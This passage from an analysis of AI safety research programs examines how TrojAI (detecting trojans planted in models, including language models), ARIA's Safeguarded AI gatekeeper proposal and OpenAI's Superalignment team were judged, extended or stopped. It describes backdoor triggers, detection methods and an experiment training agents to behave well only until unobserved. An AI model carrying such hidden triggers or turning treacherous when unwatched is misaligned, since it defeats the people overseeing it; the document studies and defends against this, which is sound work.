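A trojan is a hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model that reads traffic signs could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it has a yellow square on it. IARPA's TrojAI program set out to detect trojans in finished models without access to the training data. It was a security program, but detecting trojans resembles searching a model for hidden goals.

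The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) planned two years of work in stages of increasing difficulty. Detectors had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. An independent team would run the detectors on hidden models and calculate a log score, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% scores 0.693. The goal was to halve that to 0.347, which a detector could reach by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time.

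The next stage could begin once the research teams reached the goal. The goal was numerical and independently measured, but it had no deadline. Funding for the second year depended on "satisfactory performance", a much looser condition. All the teams were to move between stages together, so the program did not drop teams between stages, which DARPA programs often do.

The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the work expanded. It started in 2020 with image classifiers. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of AI and to mitigation, the removal of trojans, because throwing away a valuable model is often impractical. Later rounds covered malware detectors, game-playing agents and, by 2024, large language models.

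The evaluators also began to use the log score alongside the ranking score from the DeepMind study, because the log score penalizes a detector that ranks models correctly but gives badly calibrated probabilities. The two scores can differ greatly. For example, a detector that gives every model with a trojan a probability of 60%, and every clean model 55%, has a perfect ranking score of 1, but its log score is 0.655, barely better than guessing. The ranking score is reasonable if the user has other models to compare, but someone with a single purchased model needs to know whether 60% is high.

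The program found two main ways to detect trojans. One looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, which is fast but works less well on large models. The other searches backward for an input that could be the trigger, which was arguably more successful but takes far more computing. Methods that worked for one kind of AI often needed a lot of rework for another, and clean models sometimes had accidental weaknesses that looked like trojans. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan is still unsolved, and that language models make traditional detection infeasible.

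This seems to conflict with the perfect 1.0 that the best detectors from four teams scored in a language-model round. But the evaluators had made those models by training existing ones further, which Reese and colleagues say makes trojans much easier to find because a detector can examine what changed. The triggers also worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable triggers had made little difference. All four detectors would have met a stage goal based only on the original models.

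A smaller experiment suggests how far planted flaws may differ from natural ones. The evaluators tried to get simple agents to develop a "treacherous turn", behaving well only until an observer could no longer stop them. The agents never developed this behavior on their own, although the evaluators could easily train them to do it.

Results from TrojAI also give some independent support to the DeepMind team's decision. Linear probes detected trojans in language models effectively. Sparse autoencoders showed promise but had trouble isolating the trojan without labeled examples.

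None of these findings ended the program early, and it ran longer than the two years originally planned. Reese and colleagues write that it feels as if it is "ending too soon", though they expect other programs at DARPA and IARPA to continue the work. According to AFCEA, Reese hopes the program will lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models. The staged goals allowed the problem to be made harder when teams succeeded, but they were not designed for judging when teams had failed.

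### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program had a more ambitious goal. In *Safeguarded AI*, program director Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only if it could prove, within a mathematical model of the world, that the action was acceptably safe. One part of the program would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade countries to use powerful AI only with such safeguards.

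ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals offered £18 million to a single non-profit organization to do the training work. It asked applicants to propose technical milestones, which they would then agree on with ARIA's staff. The winner would report on progress and costs every quarter. Applicants also had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and predict how far general progress in AI would improve the results by the end of 2027.

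ARIA stopped the competition close to the application deadline of October 1, 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, both in Dalrymple's judgment and in measurements by the evaluator METR. Many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce would probably soon arrive without it. Dalrymple had told colleagues that the competition would probably end with no winner, but had not thought of canceling it until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

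No written criterion required this decision, and the project had no results to prompt it because work had not started. A project can lose most of its value without any sign that it will fail. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of developing a capability by 2027, and other companies independently have a 10% chance. Funding the team raises the chance that somebody succeeds by 45 percentage points, from 10% to 55%. If the other companies' chance rises to 80%, funding the team adds only 10 points, from 80% to 90%, even though the team is as good as before. A milestone that measured only the team's progress would miss this change. ARIA's question about general progress in AI was a sensible way to check for it.

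Stopping before the award also kept the cost low. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The £18 million was still available, and Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, reports that it went to the mathematical tools. Ammann had worked on the program since before it began and took over from Dalrymple as director, so the change of leadership did not bring in an outside reviewer.

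ARIA then changed the applications work as well. It had planned to choose two to four areas in July 2026 and build a usable product in each. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* updates report that the agency dropped the next call for proposals and moved the focus to cybersecurity, because rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. It let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. Ammann adds that countries now seem less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers, so the program will try to make society more resilient instead.

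These reasons are unusually specific, but the redirected program has a different purpose. Software proven correct could protect a power grid from attack without restricting what a powerful AI does elsewhere, so it would be fair to judge the new plan as a new proposal. Ammann defines success within the program's lifetime as "credible proof points", which are more open to interpretation than TrojAI's log score.

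ARIA stopped the training work because of a forecast, so it can partly check whether the decision was right without paying for that work. Applicants were supposed to propose measures for each technical objective, and ARIA could apply similar measures to general-purpose models at the end of 2027. If those models still fell short, the cancellation would look much more like a false kill.

### The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team

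OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period, both leaders resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

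Leike wrote on X that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20%. If so, this was what Cooper calls approval without resources. OpenAI presented the change as a way to integrate the work more deeply across the company.

OpenAI published no review of the team's results, so closing the team is not evidence that its methods were failing. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI stopped something promising or whether the work continued under other names.

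### What the programs had in common

| | Sparse autoencoders | TrojAI | Safeguarded AI's training work | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target published in advance | None with a pass mark | A log score for each stage | Milestones to be agreed with the winner | A four-year goal |
| Who tested progress | The team | Independent evaluators | Nobody, as work had not begun | No published test |
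| Who decided | The team | IARPA | The program director and ARIA's executives | OpenAI |
| Published reasons for the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No review of results |
| Outcome | Lower priority | Extended, then ended | Canceled before the award | Closed |

None of the four programs had a complete kill criterion, with a number, a date and a consequence. TrojAI came closest, and it ran the longest past its original plan. Safeguarded AI started with answers to most of a Heilmeier-style list of questions, but they did not include a result that would end the training work.

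At Google DeepMind and ARIA, people who had backed the work decided to stop it, although experiments on failing projects suggest that a newcomer would find it easier to stop. They may have been willing because they had little to lose. The DeepMind researchers moved to other questions in the same field, and ARIA had not yet hired anyone for the canceled work. But teams that refuse to stop seldom publish an explanation, so the known cases probably overrepresent teams that were willing to stop.

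Others can also use the DeepMind team's test to judge improved autoencoders, but the linear probe already scores 0.999 on it. A better autoencoder could match the probe but hardly beat it, so anyone who wants to show that the method is worth another try will need a task on which the probe still fails.
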